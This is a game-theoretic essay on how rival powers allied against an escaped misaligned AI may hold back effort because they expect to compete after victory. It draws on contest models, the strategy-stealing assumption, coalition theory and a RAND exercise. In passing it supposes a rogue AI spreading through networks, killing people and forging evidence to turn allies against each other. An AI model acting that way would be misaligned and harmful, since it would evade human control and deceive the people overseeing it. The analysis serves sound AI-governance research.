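# How expected rivalry after victory affects alliances against a misaligned AI

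## Allies, enemies and what comes after victory

States, companies and other groups that fight a common enemy often expect to compete with one another once they have beaten it. That expectation can change how hard each fights, what it shares with its partners, and when it stops fighting. Historians and economists have studied this effect in wars and in laboratory games. Few people have asked how it would work if the enemy were an AI system that had escaped human control.

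Suppose that the United States and China discover such a system in the data centres and networks of both countries, and that neither can remove it alone. They would have to tell each other which of their systems it had compromised, switch off computing capacity on both sides, and perhaps lend each other their best AI models to hunt it down. But each government also knows that the other will be its main competitor once the AI is defeated. Sharing a list of compromised military networks would reveal weak points to that competitor. If one side switches off its data centres and the other secretly keeps some running, the second side gains an advantage. So each has a reason to hold something back, and if both hold back enough, they will fail to defeat the AI.

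A version of this problem arose in four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Current and former officials and policy analysts played the senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading worldwide and taking over factories. Before learning this, the players saw that the right response to one suspect would ruin the response to another. If China had done it, they reasoned, it was an act of war, and the United States should mobilise to pre-empt China in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, the United States needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. They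 did not think a government could mobilise against China and seek its help at the same time.

The players struggled mainly because they did not know whom they were fighting, which is a different problem from distrusting a known ally. Nobody played China, and the exercise ended before there were any gains to divide. Still, it is significant that China was both the partner the players most needed and their main suspect.

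### Free-riding, hold-up and commitment

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call AI systems misaligned when their goals "conflict with the intentions of developers, users, or society more broadly". A misaligned AI that could bring rival powers together would be an extreme case, a system or group of systems with goals that neither its makers nor the rest of humanity want. An alliance is two or more parties who act jointly against a common enemy while keeping separate interests, with or without a treaty. Their joint effort is the total resources they spend on defeating the enemy.

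The spoils are whatever the victors can divide or fight over afterwards, such as territory, resources, technology or the power to set the rules, whether or not they came from the enemy. The forum post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* raises the worry that defeating a rogue superintelligence might mean racing to hand power to other AI systems. Those systems would still exist after the victory, and somebody would control them.

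Allies may contribute less than the fight requires for two reasons. One is free-riding, in which an ally contributes less because it also benefits from what the others contribute. This occurs even when the allies will share the spoils peacefully. The other is hold-up, in which an ally contributes less because it expects part of what the alliance wins to be wasted in a later fight over dividing it.

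A small example in *Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) separates the two. Allies A and B fight an enemy, C, for a prize of 450. In this contest model, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, and the players care only about their own winnings. The table adds a benchmark in which A and B act as a single party. This benchmark follows from the same model, since two equal rivals for the whole prize each spend effort worth a quarter of its value.

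| How A and B behave | Joint effort of A and B | Effort of C | Chance that A and B win |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a single party | 112.5 | 112.5 | 1 in 2 |
| Separately, and they will split the prize evenly | 50 | 100 | 1 in 3 |
| Separately, and they will fight each other for the prize | 18 | 72 | 1 in 5 |

Free-riding explains the fall in joint effort from 112.5 to 50. Each ally must make all of any extra effort itself, but half of the gain goes to its partner. This would happen even if A and B trusted each other completely about the division. Hold-up explains the further fall from 50 to 18. If A and B must fight for the prize after beating C, each will put 112.5 of effort into that second fight and win it half the time, so victory over C is worth only 112.5 to each of them instead of 225. Expecting this, they make less effort from the start. C also makes less effort than before, but wins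 more often.

Hold-up and free-riding need different remedies. A reliable promise to split the prize evenly would end the hold-up problem but would not reduce free-riding. A rule that made each ally contribute its full share to the war effort would deal with free-riding, but the allies would still be fighting for a prize that they were going to half destroy.

A and B would both prefer to share the 450 after C has gone, but neither can safely disarm on the other's word. In the model, an ally that spends anything against a partner who spends nothing takes the whole amount. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later be able, and tempted, to break it. Ke and colleagues describe the break-up of the wartime alliance of 1941 to 1945 as perhaps the most frequently cited case of allies who turned on each other over the spoils.

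### Whether a human majority needs an alliance

According to a well-known argument in AI alignment, human disunity would do fairly little harm as long as humans start with most of the world's resources. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of those resources and humans control 99%. One might then hope that humans will, in expectation, end up with at least 99% of the influence over the long-run future.

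The hope rests on Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy that an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would bring it about as much "flexible" influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it, which matters because people do not yet know what they want in the very long run. The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory, where a player reasons that a plan open to an opponent is open to them as well. If the AI's best plan is to make money and buy computers with it, then humans with an aligned AI of their own can do the same.

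Christiano took the arithmetic from Jessica Taylor, in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. Taylor considers a game with *n* players, each of whom chooses an action. Player *i* then receives a share *s*ᵢ of the total, where no share is negative and

*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ = 1.

The game is symmetric, meaning that if players swap actions, they swap shares and nothing else changes. Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the shares in expectation, whatever the unknown facts about the world are, if it knows the other side's strategy well enough to copy it.

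In the proof for humans with 99%, *k* is 100. The humans divide into 99 groups, each as large as the AI's side, and each group independently plays the AI's strategy. The game treats all players alike, so the 100 equal-sized groups playing the same strategy must each expect the same share. The shares add up to 1, so each group expects one hundredth, and the 99 human groups together expect 99 hundredths.

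The result guarantees less to smaller majorities. A commenter on Taylor's post noted that in some games, a coalition of nearly two thirds of the players cannot be sure of getting more than half the total.

The argument is relevant to rival allies because it requires so little cooperation. Taylor notes that the majority needs no more coordination than its opponent has. Players must act together within a group, but the groups choose their moves independently, so they could be rivals. Humanity as a whole keeps whatever one human group loses to another. If the real world worked like this, the United States and China could compete with the AI and with each other at the same time, without ever forming an alliance.

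The weak point of Taylor's game is that the shares always add up to 1, whereas real rivals can destroy what they are competing for. Suppose the 99 human groups fight among themselves and destroy half of what they own, while the AI stays out of it. Their holdings fall from 99 units to 49.5, and the AI still has 1. The AI's share of what remains rises only from 1% to just under 2%, which looks like a small setback even though humanity has lost half of what it had.

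Lukas Finnveden pointed out in a comment on Christiano's post that Taylor's argument depends on a zero-sum game, and the real world isn't one. In the real world, a party can bargain by threatening to destroy value. Small groups also have less reason to contribute to public goods, such as keeping the risk of extinction low, although they benefit from them as much as large groups do. A zero-sum model leaves out this free-riding because it fixes the total value, so the parties have no shared loss to prevent.

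Christiano himself lists both destruction and disunity among the ways the assumption could fail. If 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, the other 99% cannot copy that strategy. Unaligned AIs may also find it easier than humans do to compromise explicitly among their goals. They could then form one very efficient coalition, while humans fail to form 99 others to match it. Christiano did not expect this second failure to be a big problem, since humans who want flexible influence can divide what they produce together or hold a lottery for it. But the commitment problem remains, because either arrangement helps only if the losers accept the result afterwards.

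Christiano adds that, in practice, a large human coalition would have a better option than copying the AI's strategy, because a majority "can simply stop a minority from doing something bad". A majority surely has the strength to do so, but a group that helps stop the AI gives most of the benefit to others, including its future competitors, whereas a group that copies the AI's strategy keeps what it gains. Because stopping the AI takes joint effort, free-riding and hold-up can undermine it. Rohin Shah, in another comment on the post, expected humans with 99% of resources to keep them if they had solved the alignment problem and were not fighting among themselves, but was unsure how the world would get into that position.

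Joe Carlsmith's talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of competition, which helps classify the allies' rivalry. In the first, every participant ends up worse off than under an available alternative. For example, two powers that build huge arsenals against each other would both rather have small ones and spend the savings elsewhere. The classic remedy is coordination through credible commitments, which everyone involved has a reason to want. In the second, some competitors have an edge because of what they value. Carlsmith imagines "locusts" that want only to consume resources as fast as possible. Nobody can persuade them to waste less, because they like waste.

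A war against a misaligned AI could contain both kinds of conflict. The AI might be an enemy with which no bargain is possible. Post-victory rivalry, the competition among former allies over the spoils and the order that follows, would be closer to the arms race, in that both sides would gain by avoiding it. It is therefore easier to resolve than the conflict with the AI, at least in principle.

### The hope that a common enemy unites

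Many people would say that a danger to all humanity would end calculations of this sort. Ronald Reagan expressed that hope to the United Nations General Assembly on 21 September 1987, when he reflected on "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" if humanity faced an alien threat from beyond the Earth (Reagan Library, 1987). In the same speech he demanded that the Soviet Union leave Afghanistan and announced an agreement in principle with Moscow to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles, so he was well aware that rivals can cooperate and remain rivals. He did not discuss what would happen to their differences once the aliens had gone.

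*Will international AI alignment cooperation trump the rights of weaker countries?*, a short forum post, applies the remark to unaligned AI and discusses what the unity would look like. It raises the possibility that strong countries would keep one another in the alliance by making concessions on matters such as Taiwan or Ukraine before the fight began, to the detriment of weaker countries.

There are broadly three positions on what expected rivalry would do to an alliance against a misaligned AI:

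- Expected rivalry weakens the joint effort, because allies hold back resources and secrets that they will want against each other later.
- The common danger outweighs the rivalry, because defeat would leave nobody any spoils to compete for.
- An advance settlement removes the problem, if the allies can agree on the division beforehand and make the agreement hold.

Someone could accept parts of all three. A great danger might increase the allies' effort while distrust reduces it. The outcome would then depend on which effect is larger and whether a settlement can reduce the distrust in time.

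No human alliance has fought a war against a misaligned AI, so there is no direct evidence for any of these positions. The indirect evidence comes from laboratory contests for small sums of money, wars between states, other coalitions that split or held together after winning, and the dealings of rival powers over AI so far. None of these is a close match. Students in a laboratory can lose only a little money, and past allies could not each afterwards build for themselves the armies they had defeated.

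## The case that expected rivalry weakens an alliance

Expected rivalry can weaken an alliance even if neither ally cheats during the war and both want very much to win. Victory may be worth less to an ally that expects its partner to become a competitor, and that ally may also want to save its strength for the competition. Either can give it a reason to do less against the enemy now.

Economists developed much of the theory in the 1990s, with lobbying in mind more than war. *Group competition for rents* (Katz and Tokatlidu, 1996) studies groups that compete for a benefit and whose members then compete over how to divide it. Münster (2004), in *Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts*, knew of no earlier paper on such a two-stage contest. *Distributional Conflict and Jurisdictional Organization* (Wärneryd, 1997) applies the idea to federal states, where regions lobby against one another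 for money and the districts of the winning region then lobby against one another for shares of it. Wärneryd counted the result in favour of federalism, because a layered contest uses fewer resources than a single contest among all the districts. In a war the same saving is dangerous, because part of it comes from reduced effort against the enemy. *Olson vs. Coase* (Esteban and Sákovics, 2002) examines whether anyone would form an alliance on these terms.

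### Deriving the contest model

The example of A and B fighting C for a prize of 450 is one case of a model that works for any prize value *V*. If the allies' joint effort is *X* and C's effort is *y*, the alliance wins with probability *X*/(*X* + *y*). Each player's effort reduces their own payoff whether they win or lose.

The way to solve the model is to start at the end. Suppose that C has gone and that A and B fight over the prize under the same rule. If A spends *a* and B spends *b*, A expects to gain

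*aV*/(*a* + *b*) − *a*.

One more unit of effort raises A's expected winnings by *bV*/(*a* + *b*)². A keeps adding effort until this gain falls to 1, the value of the unit spent. B does the same, so both spend equal amounts, and setting *a* = *b* gives *a* = *V*/4. Each wins half the time and spends *V*/4, so each expects a net gain of *V*/2 − *V*/4 = *V*/4, and the fight uses up half of the prize.

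Now go back to the war against C. Let *v* be what victory over C is worth to one ally, which is *V*/2 if the allies will split the prize and *V*/4 if they will fight over it. An ally adds effort until *vy*/(*X* + *y*)² = 1. C, who would keep the whole prize, adds effort until *VX*/(*X* + *y*)² = 1. Since both expressions equal 1, *vy* = *VX*, and the alliance's chance of winning is

*X*/(*X* + *y*) = *v*/(*v* + *V*).

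The solution then depends on how much one ally expects to keep. The table gives it in general and for the prize of 450 that Ke and colleagues used.

| | A and B will split the prize | A and B will fight over it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of victory to each ally | *V*/2 = 225 | *V*/4 = 112.5 |
| Joint effort of A and B | *V*/9 = 50 | *V*/25 = 18 |
| Effort of C | 2*V*/9 = 100 | 4*V*/25 = 72 |
| Chance that A and B win | 1/3 | 1/5 |
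| Expected gain of A and B together | 2*V*/9 = 100 | 3*V*/50 = 27 |
| Expected gain of C | 4*V*/9 = 200 | 16*V*/25 = 288 |

No one gains by changing their effort. When the allies' total effort is 50 and the AI's is 100, one more unit from A raises the alliance's chance of winning by about 100/150², or 0.0044. A would receive 225 if the alliance won, so the extra unit is worth 1 to A, which equals its cost. The model fixes only the allies' total, so either A or B could supply all 50.

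The prospect of a later fight costs the allies almost three quarters of their expected gain. C's expected gain rises by 88.

The same formula covers milder and harsher rivalries. If the allies think a later fight is 50% likely, victory is worth 3*V*/8 to each, and their chance of beating C is 27%. If the later fight is certain and would use up nine tenths of the prize, their chance is about 5%. Adding allies lowers the chance of winning. With three allies, it is 25% if they will split the prize and 10% if they will fight over it.

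The commitment problem between allies is more serious if one could strike while the other is disarmed. *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) studies a game without this danger. Victorious allies choose between an even split and a fight, and an ally whose partner chooses to fight has time to fight back with full effort. In theory, allies who care only about money choose the split, because each gets *V*/2 from splitting a prize worth *V* and expects only *V*/4 from fighting over it.

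Esteban and Sákovics reached an even harsher conclusion by comparing the alliance with a free-for-all in which A, B and C fight at once. In their version, the prize is worth 1 and each further unit of effort subtracts more from a player's payoff than the one before. Three equally strong players each expect a payoff of 0.22 from the free-for-all. If A and B ally against C and then fight each other, each expects only 0.15, while C expects 0.41. C's chance of winning rises from 33% to 54%. In the free-for-all, effort counts against both rivals at once, whereas in the alliance it can win only a place in a second fight. Esteban and Sákovics also varied the players' relative strengths and found no case in which both partners gained from allying.

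The allies could also fight each other before they fight the AI. Dasgupta and Gupta (2024), in *On the Relative Sequencing of Internal and External Rent-Seeking Contests*, recall that Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, fought the Communists from 1931 to 1937 while Japan took Manchuria, under the maxim "First internal pacification, then external resistance". In their model, however, if a leader can choose the order for the whole group, a group that faces a single opponent gets the highest total payoff by dealing with that opponent first. So expected rivalry may weaken the fight against the AI without giving the allies a good reason to postpone it.

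### Other reasons to hold back

The contest model captures only one of four channels through which expected rivalry could weaken an alliance:

- Victory is worth less, which is the hold-up problem.
- Allies keep resources back for the later fight.
- Allies direct their effort to places and tasks that will improve their own position afterwards.
- Allies withhold technology and information that a future competitor could use.

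In the model, A and B begin their second fight with fresh resources and equal strength, whatever they spent on the first. They can make only one kind of effort, and no one has private information. Real allies have limited stocks of resources, choose among many tasks and know things their partners do not.

*Collective Action and Intra-group Conflict with Fixed Budgets* (Konrad and Morath, 2021) studies the problem of limited stocks. Its example comes from the television drama *Game of Thrones*, in which a queen agrees to a truce with her rival because an army of the dead threatens everyone. She plans to let the rival fight the army alone and then attack the rival's weakened forces.

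In the model, each ally has a stock of resources that is useful only for fighting the enemy and then the other ally, and only the ally itself knows how large its stock is. The allies beat the enemy if together they use at least a certain amount. The ally with more resources left then takes the whole prize.

Suppose that each ally's stock is equally likely to be any size from 0 to 1 and that beating the enemy takes 0.2. In one equilibrium, where neither ally can gain by changing its behaviour alone, an ally contributes the full 0.2 if it has at least 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The allies therefore fail whenever both have less than 0.4, which happens 16% of the time. If they could rely on an even split after victory, they would have no reason to save anything and would fail only when their combined stocks were less than 0.2, which happens 2% of the time. In the other 14% of cases, they lose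 despite having enough between them to win. Even so, the allies win 84% of the time, and Konrad and Morath emphasise that such groups often succeed.

Münster's model shows a similar loss of effort when both fights happen at once. In the model, two pairs of people divide their time among producing goods, fighting the other pair and fighting their own partner. With the simplest settings, partners who share equally spend half their time fighting the other pair, while partners who must fight for their shares spend only a quarter of their time on that and half on fighting each other. Both pairs lose the same amount of effort to infighting, so neither gains an advantage, but a single enemy with no internal rivals would lose none.

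The argument that expected rivalry weakens an alliance is hardest to make when an ally's effort in the common war also improves its later position, because rivalry can then make the alliance stronger. Niou and Zeigler's *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* assumes that the weapons an ally buys for the common war also protect it from its partner. If the alliance breaks up, the allies use those weapons in a three-sided war. If it holds and wins, each ally's share of the spoils depends on what it contributed. With three equally strong players, the alliance wins 44% of the time if it is sure to hold together and 56% of the time if there is an even chance that it will break up. The possibility of a breakup makes free-riding dangerous, because an ally that leaves all the arming to its partner will be weak if the partner turns on it.

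This is the opposite of what the contest model predicts, mainly because the two models differ on what happens to effort after the fight with C. In the contest model it is used up, like ammunition, whereas in Niou and Zeigler's model it remains available, like a tank that survives the battle. Their result also concerns alliances that can break up at any time, so it does not directly cover allies who turn on each other only after winning.

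Real wars require some efforts that allies can later turn on each other and some that only hurt the enemy. Allies who expect to become rivals might put too much into the first kind and too little into the second. In a fight against a misaligned AI, each power might eagerly build its own defensive AI systems, which would remain useful after victory. It might be much slower to switch off its data centres, even though this would hurt the AI, because it would also set the power back in the competition that followed.

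An ally may withhold information or technology because it cannot take them back after the war. Saving resources would not explain a refusal to say which networks the AI has compromised, since sharing that information uses up almost nothing. Konrad's survey *Strategic aspects of fighting in alliances* treats the transfer of information separately from free-riding, hold-up and limited budgets. An ally that keeps its best weapon design secret in an ordinary war may make up for it by sending more soldiers, but against an AI that hides in software, perhaps no amount of extra effort can make up for a missing list of infected machines.

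### Riker on coalitions that win total wars

Competition among the victors is an assumption in the models so far. The American political scientist William Riker gave a reason to expect such competition in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). He treated politics as a zero-sum game, in which winners gain only what losers lose. In such a game, a coalition should be just large enough to win, because every unnecessary member takes a share of the winnings and leaves one fewer loser to take from.

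Suppose three states have 10 units each. Two of them defeat the third and split its units equally, which leaves them with 15 each and nobody outside the coalition. If they still think in zero-sum terms, each can now gain only by taking from the other. Victory in a total war removes the loser and so turns a winning coalition into a coalition of everyone, which Riker considered worthless. He looked at the diplomacy that followed the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars and concluded that "the winning coalitions of total war do not long survive victory" (quoted in Davis, *Victims of Success?*).

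Davis pairs this with a related balance-of-power argument that once the main threat is gone, each victor is the strongest remaining danger to the others. Kenneth Waltz, an international relations theorist, added that insecure states ask who will gain more, because a partner that gains twice as much might use the surplus against them. The contest model leaves out this fear because its players care only about their own winnings. States that also worry about the gap between themselves and their partners could reject even a division that made both richer.

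Riker's argument depends heavily on his assumption that the victors keep thinking in zero-sum terms for some time after the war. Former allies could gain by trading with each other, so a coalition of everyone is far from worthless. Davis examined great-power coalitions from 1814 to 1945 and found that the balance-of-power account fitted only the collapse of the Second World War coalition, and even that only partly. He attributed quarrels between allies more to political and ideological differences than to the division of the spoils.

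A war against a misaligned AI might come closer to Riker's case than most human wars do. Davis notes that victors usually let a defeated state back into the international system within a few years, and it can then serve as a partner or a counterweight. Nobody would want to readmit a misaligned AI, so its defeat would have to be total, and the winners would then face only each other.

Even so, an alliance's collapse after victory can weaken it during the war only if the allies foresee the collapse and act on it. The French political thinker Raymond Aron, whom Davis also quotes, thought that each ally logically wants to help win without weakening itself relative to its partners.

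### Refusing to join

Besides reducing effort, foresight can stop an alliance from forming. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin showed how in *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (2008), a model of ruling groups in countries where no institution can enforce a political promise. Every player has a fixed amount of power. Any group with more than half of the power still in the game can eliminate everyone else and share out the resources. The survivors can then do the same to one another. Players want above all to survive, and after that to belong to a small ruling group, where their own share is larger. Each player therefore considers what a coalition would do next before joining it.

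If A has a strength of 5, B has 4 and C has 3, any two of them can eliminate the third.

| Coalition | First step | Next step | Who refuses to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | They eliminate C, 9 against 3 | A eliminates B, 5 against 4 | B |
| A and C | They eliminate B, 8 against 4 | A eliminates C, 5 against 3 | C |
| B and C | They eliminate A, 7 against 5 | B eliminates C, 4 against 3 | C |

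Every pair contains a weaker member who would be the next victim, so no pair forms and all three survive. C is safe from A and B because B needs C alive. As long as C exists, A does not have more than half of the total power.

The example is disturbing if C is a misaligned AI. The AI is the weakest of the three, and the two human powers could easily remove it, but the weaker human power declines to help because only the AI restrains the stronger one. The allies in the contest model fight too little, whereas in this example they never start fighting.

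Much depends on the exact numbers, though. If A and B each had a strength of exactly 4, neither could eliminate the other, and they could safely remove C together. A small shift in their relative strength would make this unsafe.

A third human power could also help. Suppose that powers with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 face an AI with a strength of 10. Their combined strength of 12 is enough to eliminate it, which leaves them in the position of the three players in the table, where none dares to help remove another. The contest model gave the opposite result, that a third ally reduces the chance of victory, because each additional ally is another claimant in a fight that uses up resources. In the model of Acemoglu and his colleagues, elimination uses up no resources, and an additional ally can deter the others from eliminating each other.

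The model also keeps everyone's power constant, but a misaligned AI might grow stronger. With A at 5 and B at 4, the AI could eliminate both as soon as its strength passed 9, so B's refusal would protect B only until then. If B expected the AI to grow that strong, it would have to choose between an AI that would later eliminate it and an ally that might do so.

### Reading the enemy as a misaligned AI

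To apply the contest model to AI, let A and B be two powers such as the United States and China, let C be a misaligned AI, and let *V* be the value of controlling the resources and technology that remain after the fight. Each step of the derivation then becomes an assumption about the world:

- The allies know that C is the enemy. The players in RAND's exercise did not.
- Defeat costs the allies only the prize and the effort they have spent. An AI that would kill them as well gives them a reason to fight that the model leaves out.
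- One ally's effort can replace the other's. If the AI can survive in one country's data centres and spread again from there, the outcome may depend on whichever ally does less.
- Some effort always brings some chance of winning. If there is a minimum below which the attempt must fail, as in Konrad and Morath's model, a small shortfall could lose the whole war.
- A and B will be equally strong when they turn on each other. If the war seems likely to leave one of them far ahead, the other has less to hope for from victory.
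- Each power acts as a single player. In practice a government, its armed forces and its AI companies may each expect something different from victory.

The model also assumes that C reduces its effort when the allies reduce theirs. C's effort drops from 100 to 72 because a weaker alliance takes less effort to beat. A misaligned AI might have no reason to reduce its effort. If it kept its effort at 100, two allies who expected to fight each other later would find a combined effort of only about 6 worthwhile, and their chance of winning would be below 6% instead of 20%.

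C also cannot influence what A and B expect of each other in the model. A real AI might offer one power help against the other, or forge evidence that one was preparing an attack. With a prize of 450, C expects to gain 200 if the allies trust each other to share it and 288 if they don't, so an enemy that understood its position would have a good reason to make them distrust each other.

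## The case that a common danger outweighs later rivalry

There are two reasons to think a misaligned AI would hold an alliance together. One is that survival is worth so much more than the spoils that the prospect of a later quarrel over them would hardly affect the allies' decisions. The other is that rivalry can make allies fight harder, because an ally that distrusts its partner is afraid of becoming weak.

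Both are versions of what economists call the common-enemy effect, in which people cooperate more when they face the same enemy. *Common-Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021) distinguishes between models in which the threat makes each player's effort more critical to the outcome and accounts based on group psychology, such as bonding against an outsider.

### Adding survival to the contest

Two years before his speech to the United Nations, Reagan asked the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev whether the Soviet Union would help if aliens attacked the United States. Gorbachev was puzzled but agreed that it would, according to SPSP, a society of social psychologists. If the attackers meant to kill everyone, he would have had little reason to ask how the gains of victory would be divided before agreeing to help.

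The contest model can include this motive. Suppose a victorious AI would kill everyone. Defeating it then gives each ally survival as well as a claim on the prize *V*. Let *S* be the value of survival to one ally, in the same units as *V*. This extension is an illustration, not a published result.

If victory is worth *a* to each ally and *c* to the enemy, the same steps as before give the alliance a chance of winning of

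*a*/(*a* + *c*).

Allies who will split the spoils have *a* = *S* + *V*/2, and allies who will fight over them have *a* = *S* + *V*/4. The table sets *V* and *c* at 450.

| Value of survival to each ally | Chance of winning if they will split the spoils | Chance of winning if they will fight over them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| 450 | 60.0% | 55.6% |
| 4,500 | 91.3% | 91.1% |

When survival is worth ten times as much as the spoils, the expected fight reduces the allies' joint effort only from 375 to 374, compared with a drop from 50 to 18 when only the spoils are at stake.

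The allies' high chances of winning depend on the AI having less at stake than they do. If it is also fighting for its existence, and victory is worth 4,950 to it, the allies' chance falls to about 49%. Even then, expecting to fight each other afterward lowers that chance by less than one percentage point.

The need to survive reduces free-riding less than it reduces hold-up, because each ally survives if the AI loses, even if its partner did most of the fighting. A single party that cared about both allies' survival would beat the original enemy 95.5% of the time. So at these stakes, free-riding lowers the allies' chance of winning by about four percentage points, while hold-up lowers it by about a fifth of a point. If this version of the argument is right, allies should worry more about sharing the burden of the war than about what will happen after it.

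### Limited budgets and the fear of domination

One objection is that this calculation ignores the allies' limited budgets, which give them a reason to save resources for the later fight.

In a second illustration, each ally has 100 units that are useful only for fighting, and the AI's effort is always 100. After victory, each ally's chance of taking all the spoils equals its share of the units the two have left. If the allies could rely on an even split, they would spend everything on the AI and win 67% of the time. If they can't rely on one and only the spoils are at stake, each spends about 37 units and they win 42% of the time. If survival is also worth 4,500 to each, they spend about 88 units each and win 64% of the time. Limited budgets therefore make later rivalry more harmful, but a strong enough wish to survive still removes most of the harm.

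A more serious objection is that some governments might regard permanent domination by a rival as almost as bad as destruction. Both illustrations assume that the loser of the later fight keeps the full value of having survived.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and uses "enmity" to measure how much a team minds a rival's success. A team values its own success at 1, an AI disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In one case, where two teams know neither their own abilities nor each other's, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk of disaster from 50% to zero.

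The enmity measure comes from a model of a race, not an alliance, but it shows what the survival argument assumes. The basic contest model assumes an enmity of 1, because an ally that loses the second fight gets nothing, just as if C had won. If we add a survival value of 4,500 that the loser keeps, enmity falls to about 0.09. Most of the effect in the table comes from that change.

Suppose survival is still worth 4,500, but an ally loses all of this value if its partner defeats it. In the contest without budgets, expecting this fight now reduces the chance of beating the AI from 91% to 73%. With budgets of 100 each, the chance drops from 67% to 42%, regardless of how much survival is worth. Because survival is now part of what the allies would fight over, raising its value gives each ally more reason to beat the AI and, in the same proportion, more reason to save resources for fighting its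 partner.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds a similar cancellation in a race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. If a disaster would strike both competitors no matter who caused it, holding back doesn't protect a competitor whose rival will go ahead anyway, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice between going first and going second. This result doesn't carry over directly to a war in which each ally's effort makes disaster less likely. But it might apply to an ally deciding whether to keep developing its own advanced AI during the war, if it was convinced that its partner was doing so.

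*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reached a more hopeful result than Tan's. As Tan summarises it, cooperation can be stable if the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since their model covers the choice before a race begins and his covers a race already under way. Allies who were racing each other when the AI escaped would start in the situation Tan models, which is the less favourable one.

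It is uncertain how states would rank domination and extinction. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that under a realist theory, in which states care above all about their own survival, being at an enemy's mercy counts as a worst case, like human extinction. In their example, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI if it builds one. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese military dominance. A government that considers loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad will build the AI.

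The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view. Discussing whether the first atomic test might burn off the atmosphere, he said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. But the fear of falling behind is also common among people who write about AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind".

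Katzke and Futerman do not conclude that cooperation is hopeless. They think that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that each state would prefer to stop if it trusted the other to stop as well. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* works out when this is true. Let *W* be the gain from winning the race with the AI under control, *D* the loss if control fails, and *q* the chance that it fails. If its rival has stopped, a country also prefers to stop when

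*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of disaster is enough to meet the condition, which does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race.

Expected rivalry does affect how much the two sides must trust each other. Suppose that disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that racing carries a 20% risk of disaster, and that each side has an even chance of winning if both race. If losing the race is only as bad as winning is good, a country should stop if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to stop. If losing is as bad as disaster, it needs to be at least 80% sure. Allies deciding whether to switch off their data centres would face a similar choice. A grave common danger could make both willing to do it, but the more they feared each other, the more proof they would need that the other would do the same.

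### Rivals who arm in advance

The second version of the position draws on Niou and Zeigler's finding that allies who distrust each other arm more heavily, because they buy their arms in advance and can use them against both the enemy and each other. This version does not require survival to be worth more than the spoils.

In their model, A and B face an enemy, C, and the three of them start with total resources of 1. Each turns some of its resources into arms and keeps the rest as wealth, which a victor can seize. With probability *v*, the alliance breaks up and all three fight one another. If C starts with a share *w* of the resources, the chance that C loses is

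(1 + *w* + *v*(1 − *w*))/3.

This rises with *v*. As the chance of a breakup goes from zero to one half among three equal players, each ally raises its spending on arms from 30% to 46% of its resources. C spends 74% in both cases, so it becomes more likely to lose.

The result is less encouraging than it looks because it counts any defeat of C as a success, including one in which the alliance has collapsed and A or B wins a three-sided war. When a breakup is certain, C loses two times in three, but only because two of the three equal players are labelled allies. Arming also uses up wealth. According to the model's formulas, equal allies gain most from distrust when the chance of a breakup is one in four, and even then each expects only about 1% more than with a fully reliable partner.

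The enemy, C, expects to gain about 36% less when the alliance has an even chance of breaking up than when it is secure. In the basic contest model, the enemy had good reason to make the allies distrust each other. In this model, it would do better to reassure them that the alliance will last, so that they go back to free-riding.

The weaker partner provides the extra arms. Niou and Zeigler give an example in which the stronger ally has 46% of all resources, the weaker has 29% and the enemy has 25%. If the allies trust each other completely, the formula predicts that the stronger one spends about 37% of its resources on arms and the weaker one only about 1%. With an even chance of a breakup, the stronger ally spends slightly less, about 35%, while the weaker one spends 45%. This is the reverse of the usual complaint about alliances, that small members leave the work to large ones. In a war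 against a misaligned AI, the power that was behind in AI would have the most reason to arm, because it would be in the most danger from its partner afterwards.

Allies can help a partner without strengthening themselves. After Iran's revolution of 1978–79, Saudi Arabia and its smaller neighbours paid for Saddam Hussein's war against Iran. Niou and Zeigler recount that these states also formed the Gulf Cooperation Council and moved closer to the United States, in case Saddam later turned on them. He invaded Kuwait in 1990. The precautions fit the model because they offered protection from both Iran and Iraq, but the payments do not, because they strengthened the partner whom the Gulf states feared.

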